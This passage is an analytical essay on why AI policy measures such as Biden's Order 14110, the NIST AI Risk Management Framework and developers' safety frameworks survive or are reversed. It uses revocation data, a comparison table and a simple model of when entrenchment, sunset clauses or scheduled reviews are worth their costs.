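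*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) extended the data to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents had never revoked 74 percent of them, and revoked only about 11 percent in the next full presidential term. Revocation in that term was about 4.5 percentage points more likely when the next president came from the other party.

The size of such effects is uncertain. In a supplement, Lowande and Poznansky note that Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 mostly obsolete orders with one signature in 1986, about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. They also found that some of her estimates changed direction depending on which other variables they included. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most consistent.

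Counting only revocations also leaves out amendments. Thrower's later manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, reports that presidents eventually altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, revoking 31 percent and amending 21 percent. They altered fewer when they faced an opposing Congress, which Trump did not in 2025.

By any of these standards, Trump revoked an exceptionally large share of his predecessor's orders in 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders, or 64 percent, within a year. Biden's orders on almost any subject were at risk, so the loss of Order 14110 is weak evidence that AI policy is especially fragile. Conflict with Congress doesn't explain the loss either. Biden signed the order while Republicans controlled the House, but Trump's two main first-term AI orders survived even though he signed them while Democrats controlled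 it.

Agencies are less permanent than their reputation suggests. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 of them had ended by 1997. The paper gives this share as 62 percent, but the correct figure is 59 percent, as reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Lewis estimated each agency's chance of ending in a given year if it had lasted until then. That chance was about 67 percent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency began. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

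In an invented example, an agency created by executive action has a 6 percent chance of ending each year under a friendly president, and an agency created by statute has a 3 percent chance. Under a hostile president, these chances rise to about 10 and 5 percent. The agency created by executive action then has a 66 percent chance of surviving the hostile president's four-year term, and the statutory agency has an 81 percent chance. The statute helps considerably, but even the agency without one will probably survive.

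The US AI Safety Institute would count as a survivor under Lewis's rules. He treated an agency as terminated if it and all its functions ended, or if its name, location and function all changed. The institute has changed its name twice and lost some tasks, but it is still part of NIST. Lewis acknowledges that his count of terminated agencies might be higher if it included those whose missions had changed fundamentally.

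Good work may not protect an agency much. Research on British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 found that ministers tended to close those that earlier ministers had created, especially agencies that got a lot of press attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than others.

Programmes are most vulnerable when they are young. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) tracked all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. Cuts, alterations and closures were more common when control of Congress changed parties, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that, by Berry, Burden and Howell's estimate, a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. Over the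 decade, that compounds to a 34 to 40 percent chance. Every AI measure from 2023 and 2024 is still in its first ten years.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied a much longer period, using more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. He used a regression discontinuity design, comparing policies that passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Luck plays a large part in votes that close, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. A century later, just under 80 percent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrow losers, which had passed at some later date. Winning the original vote therefore still raised a policy's chance of being in force by about 40 percentage points.

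Freitas-Groff's best explanation for why policies last is that people stop paying attention to an issue after the vote. Policies persisted less when interest in them was likely to grow. This is a bad sign for AI measures, because AI keeps getting more capable and more people use it every year.

### What protects a policy

Statutes and final rules take longer to undo than orders, but this only matters if a later government wants to undo them. The other protections mostly work by changing what later governments want or what they could gain from a reversal.

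One reason some measures survive is that they create their own supporters. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik compared reforms that lasted with reforms that unravelled. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, carriers reorganised their routes around hubs, new airlines entered the market, and Congress closed the board that had controlled fares. Reversing deregulation would have been very disruptive. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks, but it left the same lobbyists and congressional committees in place, and they gradually brought tax breaks back.

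Executive action can create supporters too. *Persistent unilateral action* (Foster 2025) models a president whose order strengthens a group so much that the next president cannot easily reverse the order. One of its examples is Obama's guidance telling prosecutors not to interfere with state cannabis markets. Trump's first administration withdrew the guidance but did not then crack down on the industry.

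Measures can also undermine their own support, as Andrew Jordan and Brendan Moore stressed in *Durable by Design?* (2020), a study of European climate policies on emissions trading, biofuels and cars. The EU's biofuel targets, for example, drew opposition from environmental groups once it became clear that growing fuel crops could lead to deforestation.

Developers' reports under Order 14110 had few defenders, partly because companies sent them to the Commerce Department in confidence, so no researcher, insurer or customer outside government came to rely on them. By contrast, the National AI Research Resource gave computing power to more than 150 research teams in its first year, and each team had a reason to want more.

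Freitas-Groff's results challenge this theory, because he found no evidence that the policies in his data had created their own support. The two accounts may apply to different situations. Most state laws in his data could last simply because nobody revisited them, but Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order. A measure facing that kind of review needs someone to defend it.

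Rules are also more likely to survive once companies have spent money complying with them. After a company has hired staff and changed its procedures, repeal can save it only the running costs. The company may even prefer to keep the rule so that new competitors have to pay as well. This protection takes time to develop. Trump's officials abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply with it, when repeal could still save those companies nearly the whole cost.

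Low visibility also helps, because a president gains little from cancelling something voters have never heard of. Few voters could name their government's chief AI officers or know that agencies publish inventories of their AI systems, and both the positions and the inventories lasted. But an obscure measure can also fall into disuse without anyone noticing.

Finally, some work is hard to undo once officials have finished it. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents revoked 21 percent of orders that directly released, moved or assigned government property or staff, compared with 30 percent of orders that set rules or started a process. For instance, Biden could stop construction of Trump's border wall in 2021, but the miles already built stayed up.

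Most of Order 14110 probably falls into the second group, since Biden mainly told officials to write, plan and report. Some of the results were still hard to take back. A company that has downloaded NIST's guidance can keep using it whatever NIST does next, whereas a proposed regulation has very little effect until it becomes final.

### The NIST framework

The AI Risk Management Framework had nearly all these protections. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, required NIST to develop a voluntary framework within two years and update it periodically. NIST published the framework in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed his order.

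NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions. An organisation *governs* by deciding who is responsible, *maps* what could go wrong and for whom, *measures* those risks, and *manages* them by acting on what it finds. Each organisation decides how much of this to do, and NIST doesn't check whether it has done it.

Companies find a shared vocabulary useful when they deal with each other. A bank buying software to assess loan applications can ask the seller to describe its safeguards under the four headings, and the seller can give the next customer much the same answer. A company that has organised its policies and training this way has a modest reason to want the framework to continue. But nobody has to report using the framework, so it is hard to know how many companies use it, or how thoroughly.

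States then gave NIST's work legal weight. Colorado's 2024 law would have let companies use compliance with the framework as part of a defence, but the state replaced that law before it took effect. Texas went further in a law that Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed in June 2025. Under that law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. NIST wrote the profile under an order from Biden that Trump had revoked five months before Abbott signed the law.

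Trump's 2025 instruction to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change was fairly mild. The language on diversity is mainly in one of the six categories under "govern", so NIST could delete it without changing the structure that companies use.

The framework's content is less protected than its existence. Congress required NIST to have a framework but did not specify its text. Texas law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so weakening the profile would also weaken what Texas expects of companies. A future administration could keep the title and the four functions but remove most of the useful advice, and contracts and laws would still cite the framework.

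### The companies' own frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks are among the most durable results of the early period, although they began as voluntary. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, sixteen companies promised governments in Seoul that they would each publish one.

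Meta, Amazon and xAI published their frameworks in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, the deadline set in Seoul. Trump had revoked Biden's order weeks earlier, and his administration was not pressing companies to keep the promise. The timing is good evidence that the Seoul commitment still influenced them. It is weaker evidence for Anthropic, whose framework predates that commitment. Companies may also publish frameworks to reassure customers or to influence future regulation.

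By the time California required large developers to have these frameworks in January 2026, the leading companies had already written them and assigned staff to carry them out. The law therefore required relatively little extra work from them, which probably made it easier to pass. It also made the frameworks enforceable, unlike the original promises.

Companies can still rewrite their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California requires large developers to publish and explain major changes within 30 days, but it sets no minimum standard for the frameworks. A framework could therefore stay in place while its requirements become steadily weaker.

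### Eight measures compared

The table scores eight measures on four factors, as each stood when the government changed. A score of 2 is the most protective.

- **Legal form:** 0 if a signature or instruction could end the measure, 1 for a final rule, 2 for a statute or work that a statute requires.
- **Industry support:** 0 if the main companies affected fought it, 2 if leading ones supported it, 1 if they were divided or had little at stake.
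- **Party label:** 0 if the successor had campaigned against it, 2 if both parties clearly backed it, 1 for anything in between.
- **Completion:** 0 if its main duties had not begun, 1 if it was running but needed continuing work, 2 if it was a finished product.

| Measure | Legal form | Industry support | Party label | Completion | Total | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
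| Developers' reports under Order 14110 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Ended on the first day |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Never enforced, mostly repealed |
| Federal AI use (M-24-10) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Replaced, most safeguards kept |
| DNA screening framework | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Lapsed, then replaced with a stricter version |
| US AI Safety Institute | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Kept, with a narrower mission |
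| Limits on investment in Chinese technology | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Written into statute |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | In force, most fines deferred |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Kept, revision ordered |

The separate columns are more useful than the totals, which match the outcomes suspiciously well. Anyone scoring these measures now already knows what happened to them, and a different judge could reasonably change several totals by a point or two.

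Legal form alone is a poor guide to which measures survived. A signature or instruction could have ended four of the eight, but only one of those four, the developers' reports, ended without a replacement. The Diffusion Rule had a stronger legal form than any of them, but Trump's officials abandoned it within four months.

The two measures that were most clearly lost both had determined opponents. Trump had promised to repeal Order 14110, and chip companies had fought the Diffusion Rule from the start. None of the other six measures scored 0 for industry support or party label, and all six lasted or came back in some form. A measure's legal form seems to affect how hard it is to reverse, while opposition seems to affect whether anyone is willing to make the effort.

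Being unfinished made Canada's AI bill and the two rules proposed by Biden's Commerce Department very easy to drop, and may have been the reason they failed. The table leaves out measures like these, which never became final. Among the measures it includes, completion looks unimportant, since South Korea's Act survived even though its duties had not begun.

Several cases don't fit the pattern well. DNA screening had support from both parties and from major suppliers, but its replacement still came fifteen months late, which suggests that support doesn't help much if officials don't get the work done.

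Colorado's AI Act was a statute, but the state replaced it without a change of government. Federal advice on AI and job discrimination was finished, published and voluntary, but the agency responsible still took it off its website. Trump had seemed to like the idea behind Biden's order on federal land for data centres, but he revoked it anyway, perhaps more because it was Biden's than because of what it did.

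Seven of the eight measures went through the same American change of government, and the same president, Congress and staff cuts affected all of them, so they are not really seven separate tests. Lewis, by contrast, could compare 251 agency closures under ten presidents.

The factors also tend to occur together. A measure that costs companies little usually attracts less opposition, which makes it easier for both parties to support and for officials to finish. Eight cases are too few to tell which of these advantages helped measures survive.

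### Copying the survivors

Many of the measures that survived required very little. The NIST framework is voluntary, the American institute cannot make a developer hand over a model, and most chief AI officers already had another senior job. South Korea's Act has stricter requirements, but the government is not yet fining most companies that break them.

Binding rules can do more good than voluntary measures even if most of the rules don't survive, so studying only these survivors could wrongly suggest that the best AI measure is a voluntary one with no penalties. Suppose governments adopt ten voluntary guidelines and ten binding rules, and that nine guidelines and three rules survive. Three-quarters of the survivors are voluntary, but if each surviving guideline prevents one serious accident and each surviving rule prevents five, the guidelines prevent nine accidents and the rules prevent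 fifteen.

The real ratio could be better or worse than five to one, and nobody has measured it for AI. The choice of which kind of measure to use should depend on both its survival rate and how much it achieves while it lasts.

The Diffusion Rule and the investment restrictions were both demanding, but the investment restrictions had more support in Congress, and investors already had to obey them when Trump took office. Companies did not have to comply with the Diffusion Rule for another four months, which gave its opponents time to persuade the new administration. Officials who want a demanding rule to last could therefore try to win votes from both parties and have the rule take effect well before an election, without first making it voluntary.

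## Is easy reversal a virtue or a weakness?

Supporters of an AI measure can often make it harder to undo, for instance by writing it into statute or giving companies a reason to defend it. Whether they should is a separate question, because a mistaken measure can last as long as a good one, and in 2023 nobody could be sure which measures were mistaken. Economists and lawyers debated this problem for decades before anyone applied their arguments to AI.

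### The case for keeping measures reversible

The economic argument rests on option value, the value of being able to change a decision once people know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that delays damming a valley can still build the dam later, but it cannot get the valley back once the dam is built. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out this difference. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the activity to some extent.

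Suppose a dam is worth 6 if engineers build it today and 5 if they build it in ten years. There is a 40 percent chance that people will come to value the untouched valley at 12, and a 60 percent chance that they will put no value on it. If the government had to make a permanent decision today, it would build, because the valley is worth only 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 on average. But if it can wait ten years and find out, it will keep the valley if people value it and build the dam if they don't. Waiting is then worth 4.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.8, which is 1.8 more than building today.

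The same reasoning favours AI rules that a government can drop if the danger turns out to be small. It can also favour restricting AI. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, so publication is like building the dam. A temporary rule against publication keeps both options open. Anyone who appeals to option value in a debate about AI rules therefore has to say whether the rule or the activity it restricts is hard to undo. *Metis AI* (2026) applies Arrow and Fisher's argument to actions that AI systems take on their own, and warns that a system designed to maximise expected value will tend to undervalue the flexibility it gives up.

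*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) is about companies deciding when to adopt AI, but parts of it apply to governments. A company that waits stays flexible, but its staff learn nothing, so a small trial may be worth paying for. According to the paper, a chance to decide later is a real option only if someone will make a meaningful decision when the time comes. If a new government repeals a measure regardless of the evidence, the measure's reversibility loses its intended value.

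Easy reversal also serves democracy, because voters who replace a government expect the new one to be able to change policy. American law has long held that one legislature cannot bind the next. In 1879, for example, the Supreme Court held that Ohio's legislature could not permanently make the town of Canfield the county seat. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) reports that the Court regards this principle as an axiom, but argues that the principle is wrong.

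Rules can also become outdated. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) welcomes the EU's AI Act but warns that overly specific rules can become a trap as technology, the economy and society change. Computing thresholds are a likely example. A developer can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, but a threshold that counts only the computation used in training won't reflect that improvement.

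Governments may also be most likely to write such rules when they know least. Gersen (2007) explains in *Temporary Legislation* that people judge a new risk partly by how easily they can picture it, so they often overestimate it at first and press politicians to act. But Gersen adds that people may have been too complacent before they noticed the risk, in which case the pressure to act could improve policy.

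### The case for durability

A government can sometimes do worse by keeping its freedom to choose. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody lived. If the government only says that it won't build flood defences there, people may build houses anyway, because they expect it to protect the houses once they exist. The government then pays for defences that a law against building on the plain would have made unnecessary.

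Before Kydland and Prescott's work, as Fischer (1988) explains, discretion in monetary policy seemed at least as good as any rule, because a government with discretion could always choose to do what the rule required. This argument did not account for people acting on what they expect a government to do later. In its summary of their work, the Nobel Prize committee (2004) calls this a time consistency problem and says it affects many policies, including taxes.

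AI developers have to make similar guesses. Suppose better protection for model weights would cost a company 6 once and save it 4 in penalties each presidential term. If the rule is sure to last two terms, the company saves 8, which is more than it spends. If the next president will repeal the rule with probability r, the expected saving is 4 + 4(1 − r), which falls below 6 once r is above 0.5. The company then does better to skip the work from the start and pay the penalty, so the expectation of repeal weakens the rule while it is still in force.

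Agencies face the same difficulty when they recruit, because a specialist with a good job elsewhere may not want to join an office that could close after the next election.

Durability matters most when a lapse does harm that no later government can repair. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models what happens to human skills as people hand tasks to AI. In the model, a society that has fully delegated a skill and then loses the AI cannot recover the skill through policy alone. Modest amounts of compulsory practice preserve a disproportionate share of the skill, but only if the practice continues. If a government suspended the requirement for long enough, reinstating it might no longer help.

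*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models institutions that lose their own competence as they rely on AI. It puts the point of no return at 8 to 12 years if competence erodes quickly, 15 to 20 years in the middle case and 40 to 50 years if it erodes slowly. The paper presents the existence of such a point as its robust finding, but the dates matter more for choosing between durable and reversible measures. One hostile president could use up much of an 8 to 12 year window, while 40 to 50 years would leave ten or more presidential terms in which to correct a mistake. Both papers rely on stylised models, so they show how irreversible harm could arise but are weak evidence of how likely it is.

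### A two-term model

A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. A government adopts a measure against a risk that is real with probability p. In each term, the measure brings a benefit B if the risk is real and a loss C if it is not. By the end of the first term, everyone can tell whether the risk is real.

A durable measure stays in force in the second term whether or not the risk proved real. With probability r, the successor repeals a reversible measure regardless of the evidence. Otherwise, the successor keeps it only if the risk proved real.

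The two kinds of measure do equally well in the first term, so only the second term matters. Their expected values in that term are:

- Durable: pB − (1 − p)C
- Reversible: (1 − r)pB

Durability is better when pB − (1 − p)C > (1 − r)pB. Subtracting pB from both sides and rearranging gives rpB > (1 − p)C, or

r > (1 − p)C / (pB).

The term rpB is the expected benefit lost to arbitrary repeal, and (1 − p)C is the expected loss from being unable to repeal a measure that has proved unnecessary.

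| p | B | C | Durable measure, second term | Reversible measure, second term | Durability is better if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 1.6 | 3 × (1 − r) | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 2 | 28.6 | 30 × (1 − r) | 0.047 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | −0.8 | 1 × (1 − r) | 1.8 |

When the measure prevents moderate harm, durability is better only if the chance of arbitrary repeal is at least nearly 50 percent. When the measure prevents harm ten times as great, a 5 percent chance is enough. In the last row the threshold is 1.8, and since no probability can exceed 1, reversibility is always better. The threshold rises above 1 whenever a measure's expected cost exceeds its expected benefit on the original estimate of the risk, and nobody should want to lock in such a measure.

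The value of r is hard to estimate, but past revocation rates for executive orders give a rough range, from an average of 11 percent in the next full term to 64 percent for Biden's orders under Trump. At 0.11, reversibility would be better in the first row and durability in the second. At 0.64, durability would be better in both. These rates overstate r to the extent that presidents had good reasons for revoking orders, and understate it because officials can also understaff a measure instead of revoking it.

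People will also disagree about which repeals count as arbitrary. A president who thinks there is only a 2 percent chance that a risk is real may repeal a measure in good faith, while the measure's supporters think the president is ignoring the evidence. Much of the argument over durability is about the value of p, which the model cannot determine.

### What the model leaves out

The model's threshold of 0.47 depends on four assumptions: people learn the truth within one term, a successor must either keep a measure whole or repeal it, nobody brings back a repealed measure, and a mistaken measure does only the harm its authors expected. Changing these assumptions one at a time moves the threshold a long way.

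| Change to the first case (p = 0.3, B = 10, C = 2) | Durability is better if r exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Slow learning: there is only a 50 percent chance of clear evidence by the second term, and without it a reasonable successor keeps the measure | 0.30 |
| Partial repair: a successor can halve the cost of a durable measure that proved unnecessary | 0.23 |
| Later re-adoption: if the risk is real, the government restores a repealed measure halfway through the second term | 0.93 |
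| Greater harm: an unnecessary measure costs 20 per term instead of 2 | 4.7 |

Easy reversal is useful only to a government that has learned something, so slow learning favours durable measures. For many AI risks, four years may not be long enough to learn much. A term without a major AI-assisted attack could mean that the danger was small, that safeguards worked or that the world was lucky.

Durability is also less of a drawback when a government can soften a law without repealing it. South Korea's ministry did this with the AI Basic Act through its decree and grace period.

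Re-adoption has the opposite effect, and it does happen, as it did with pre-release review in 2026. But restoring a measure recovers only its future benefits. If someone had stolen a dangerous model's weights during the gap, a new order would not have got them back.

The last row gives the strongest reason for caution about making a measure hard to repeal. A rule might entrench a few large developers or push research into countries with worse safeguards, and the same protections that preserve good rules would make that rule hard to remove.

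The model also leaves out Kydland and Prescott's point. It assigns both kinds of measure the same value in the first term, although companies that expect repeal may comply less from the start. The omission makes reversibility look better than it should for rules that require large investments, but it matters less for a reporting duty that a few staff can handle.

### The debate over entrenchment

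Entrenchment means deliberately making a measure hard for later governments to undo. Posner and Vermeule illustrate formal entrenchment with a ban on bicycles in a park. An ordinary statute contains only the ban. An entrenching statute also requires a two-thirds majority to repeal either the ban or the two-thirds requirement itself. If the requirement did not cover itself, a simple majority could repeal it first and then the ban.

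American courts would probably not uphold such a clause in an AI statute, but Posner and Vermeule argue that legislatures should be free to write one. A government could borrow more cheaply if lenders knew that a bare majority could not cancel its debts. Legislators could also settle a contentious matter and move on to other business. Posner and Vermeule point out that nobody objects to sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, even though these also affect what a later legislature must do to get the law it wants.

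They answer the democratic objection by pointing out that every legislature limits its successors. Suppose legislators replace the park's smooth paths with gravel. A later majority that wants to allow bicycles must pay to pave the paths, and may decide it costs too much. Bicycles then stay out, just as they would under a two-thirds rule, but hardly anyone would call laying the gravel undemocratic.

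The comparison is incomplete, because a majority that cares enough about cycling can pay for new paths, but a 55 percent majority can't buy the votes it lacks under a two-thirds rule. Sterk (2003) objects that Posner and Vermeule never settle whether courts should enforce entrenched laws, and warns that interest groups could use such laws to protect their gains at the expense of later generations. Posner and Vermeule had anticipated the point about interest groups. They thought lobbyists might pay more to obtain an entrenched law but would then spend less defending it, so their total spending might not rise.

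One of their main examples is now weaker. They described the Senate's 60-vote rule for ending debate as a classic entrenchment because the Senate's rules protected it from change by a simple majority. In 2013 and 2017, simple majorities exempted nominations from it by reinterpreting the rules. The 60-vote rule still protects most statutes, including any future AI statute, but only as long as most senators want to keep it.

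Politicians can also entrench a policy without a special voting rule. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call this functional entrenchment and describe three methods: strengthening allies or weakening opponents, changing who belongs to the political community, and moving decisions to a body that will stay sympathetic. Franklin Roosevelt used the first method with Social Security, which created millions of beneficiaries who would defend it. He boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme.

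Levinson and Sachs argue that courts police formal entrenchment while mostly ignoring functional entrenchment, although both can do the same harm or good. Formal entrenchment is at least easy to see. Functional entrenchment can also distort the policy itself. For instance, a carbon tax may cut emissions more efficiently, but tradable permits create owners who will lobby to keep the system, so a government worried about repeal has a reason to choose permits.

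Legislators face similar temptations in AI policy. The yearly audits that Illinois will require of large developers will give auditing firms a steady income and a reason to defend the law, whether or not the audits make any model safer. A legislator who cared only about making a law last might choose audits over a cheaper requirement that no firm profits from.

### Opponents can entrench too

The same features that make an AI rule hard to repeal can also make a ban on AI rules hard to repeal. If Congress barred the states from regulating AI without replacing their laws, a later majority would have to pass another statute to lift the ban. The three-year limit in the June 2026 House draft would avoid this. The Congressional Review Act can also constrain a later government, because it bars agencies from reissuing overturned rules.

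International agreements can make domestic policy harder to reverse. Levinson and Sachs describe how the Federal Reserve, which is already relatively insulated from politics, set capital requirements for American banks through an agreement with foreign central banks, so changing them would also have meant breaking that agreement. A government could similarly use a treaty to protect AI safeguards, or a trade agreement to promise not to impose any.

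In the model, both kinds of lock-in do worse in the second term than a government that always follows the evidence. In the first case, a durable rule does worse by 1.4, because it stays even if it is useless. A durable ban on rules does worse by 3, because the government cannot act even if the risk is real. When p is 0.1, the order reverses, and the durable rule does worse by 1.8 and the durable ban by 1. Someone who thinks the risk is unlikely can therefore argue for preemption in the same way that a worried person argues for an entrenched safeguard.

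Levinson and Sachs accept that entrenchment is sometimes justified, depending on how the risk of locking in a bad policy compares with the risk of mistakenly reversing a good one. They cite the law professor Richard Lazarus, who wanted to protect climate legislation from short-term interests but rejected an absolute ban on amending it as too extreme. The same restraint makes sense for AI, because today's legislators are likely to be wrong about many details even if they are right that AI is dangerous.

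### Sunset clauses

A measure with a sunset clause expires if legislators do nothing, whereas a permanent measure continues. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent 80 percent chance of favouring a measure. If it is permanent, it ends only if all three turn against it, so it survives with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. If it has a sunset clause, it survives only if all three agree to renew it, with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The gap is smaller in reality because parties often control more than one of these institutions.

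Gersen thinks a sunset clause is often worth the risk for new dangers. Legislators decide again when they know more and public alarm may have faded. They also meet the same lobbyists again, so at the renewal they may punish a company that misled them the first time. This could be especially useful for AI, because developers know far more about their models than legislators do. But Gersen notes that when the first decision was probably right, a sunset clause mainly adds work and gives opponents a chance to end the law.

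Experience with sunset clauses is discouraging. Many American states adopted them for their agencies in the late 1970s, and Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's verdict that they abolished only trivial regulations. Kysar (2011) concludes that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Some clauses are not even meant to end the law they apply to. George W. Bush's tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were set to expire, which made them look cheaper, but Levinson and Sachs report that their supporters designed them to create political pressure for an extension.

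The federal ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, despite proposals to make it permanent. An AI safeguard could also lapse, especially if its benefits were accidents that never happened.

Sunset clauses may not even help a law to pass. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read about a law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and either no sunset clause, a fixed expiry date, or an expiry that depended on an evaluation. Sunset clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones.

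The experiment tested members of the public on health policy in autumn 2019, when Republicans held the presidency. Legislators bargaining over AI might behave differently, but the result is still a reason to doubt that supporters of AI rules can win over opponents simply by promising that the rules will expire.

*After the sunset* argues that temporary legislation can still affect how people behave after it expires. For example, a developer that built a testing team to comply with a five-year rule might keep the team in the sixth year.

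### Scheduled reviews and adjustable thresholds

A scheduled review obliges officials to reconsider a measure but leaves it in force if they do nothing. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends review processes linked to levels of risk and capability. Such reviews suit AI better than reviews on a fixed calendar, because a rule could become outdated within months or remain adequate for years.

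Reviews fail when nobody has to act on them, or when the reviewers already know what they are supposed to find. In January 2025, Trump asked officials to review Biden's AI work for obstacles to American dominance, but not to assess whether the measures had reduced any danger. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes state legislatures also using reviews to gain bargaining power over the executive, since a board that may expire has a reason to please the people who decide whether to renew it. A review by an independent auditor who must publish the evidence would be harder to misuse, although politicians could still ignore it.

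Legislators can write a lasting duty into statute and let an agency adjust the threshold at which it applies. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes the EU's AI Act as hard to amend but notes that the European Commission can update parts of it through delegated acts, using powers the legislators gave it. The Commission can change the Act's computing threshold this way.

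An agency may be too slow to keep a computing threshold up to date. If developers halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year, then after three years a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations will be able to do what once took 10²⁶. The agency would have to lower its threshold to an eighth of the original to cover the same abilities. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) doubts that ordinary American rulemaking can move that fast, but suggests that some AI rules might qualify for the exceptions for military, foreign or emergency matters. Those exceptions would let an agency update a threshold quickly, but an agency hostile to the rule could use them to raise the threshold just as quickly.

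A statute could reduce this danger by limiting how far an agency may raise a threshold in one year, or by requiring it to publish its reasons first. Tight limits would bring back the original problem, because an agency that had set the threshold too low would struggle to correct it.

### Lasting institutions with changeable rules

The remaining design makes the institution durable and leaves most of its rules open to change. Central banks are the usual model. Legislators give a bank a long-term goal and some independence, and the bank adjusts interest rates as conditions change. An AI regulator could similarly have a permanent duty to measure dangerous abilities but change its tests with every generation of models.

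This keeps expertise in place and avoids writing today's technical ideas into law, but it depends on who runs the institution. The US AI Safety Institute, for example, kept its testers but lost part of its mission. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress also has less power to protect the heads of a new regulator from dismissal. An institution with broad discretion and a hostile leader could do less for safety than a fixed rule, and its continued existence might persuade the public that AI was still being overseen.

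Legislators could partly solve this problem by deciding separately how durable each duty should be. Detailed technical requirements are poor candidates for entrenchment because they are likely to become outdated and can cost a great deal if they are wrong. A duty to tell the government about large training runs and the results of dangerous-capability tests is a much better candidate. If it costs companies 0.2 per term instead of 2, the threshold in the first case falls from 0.47 to 0.047, so even a small chance of arbitrary repeal would justify making it durable. This assumes that the reports bring the same benefit as a more demanding rule, which they might not unless officials acted on them. But the reports would also speed up learning, giving later governments better grounds for keeping or repealing the other duties.
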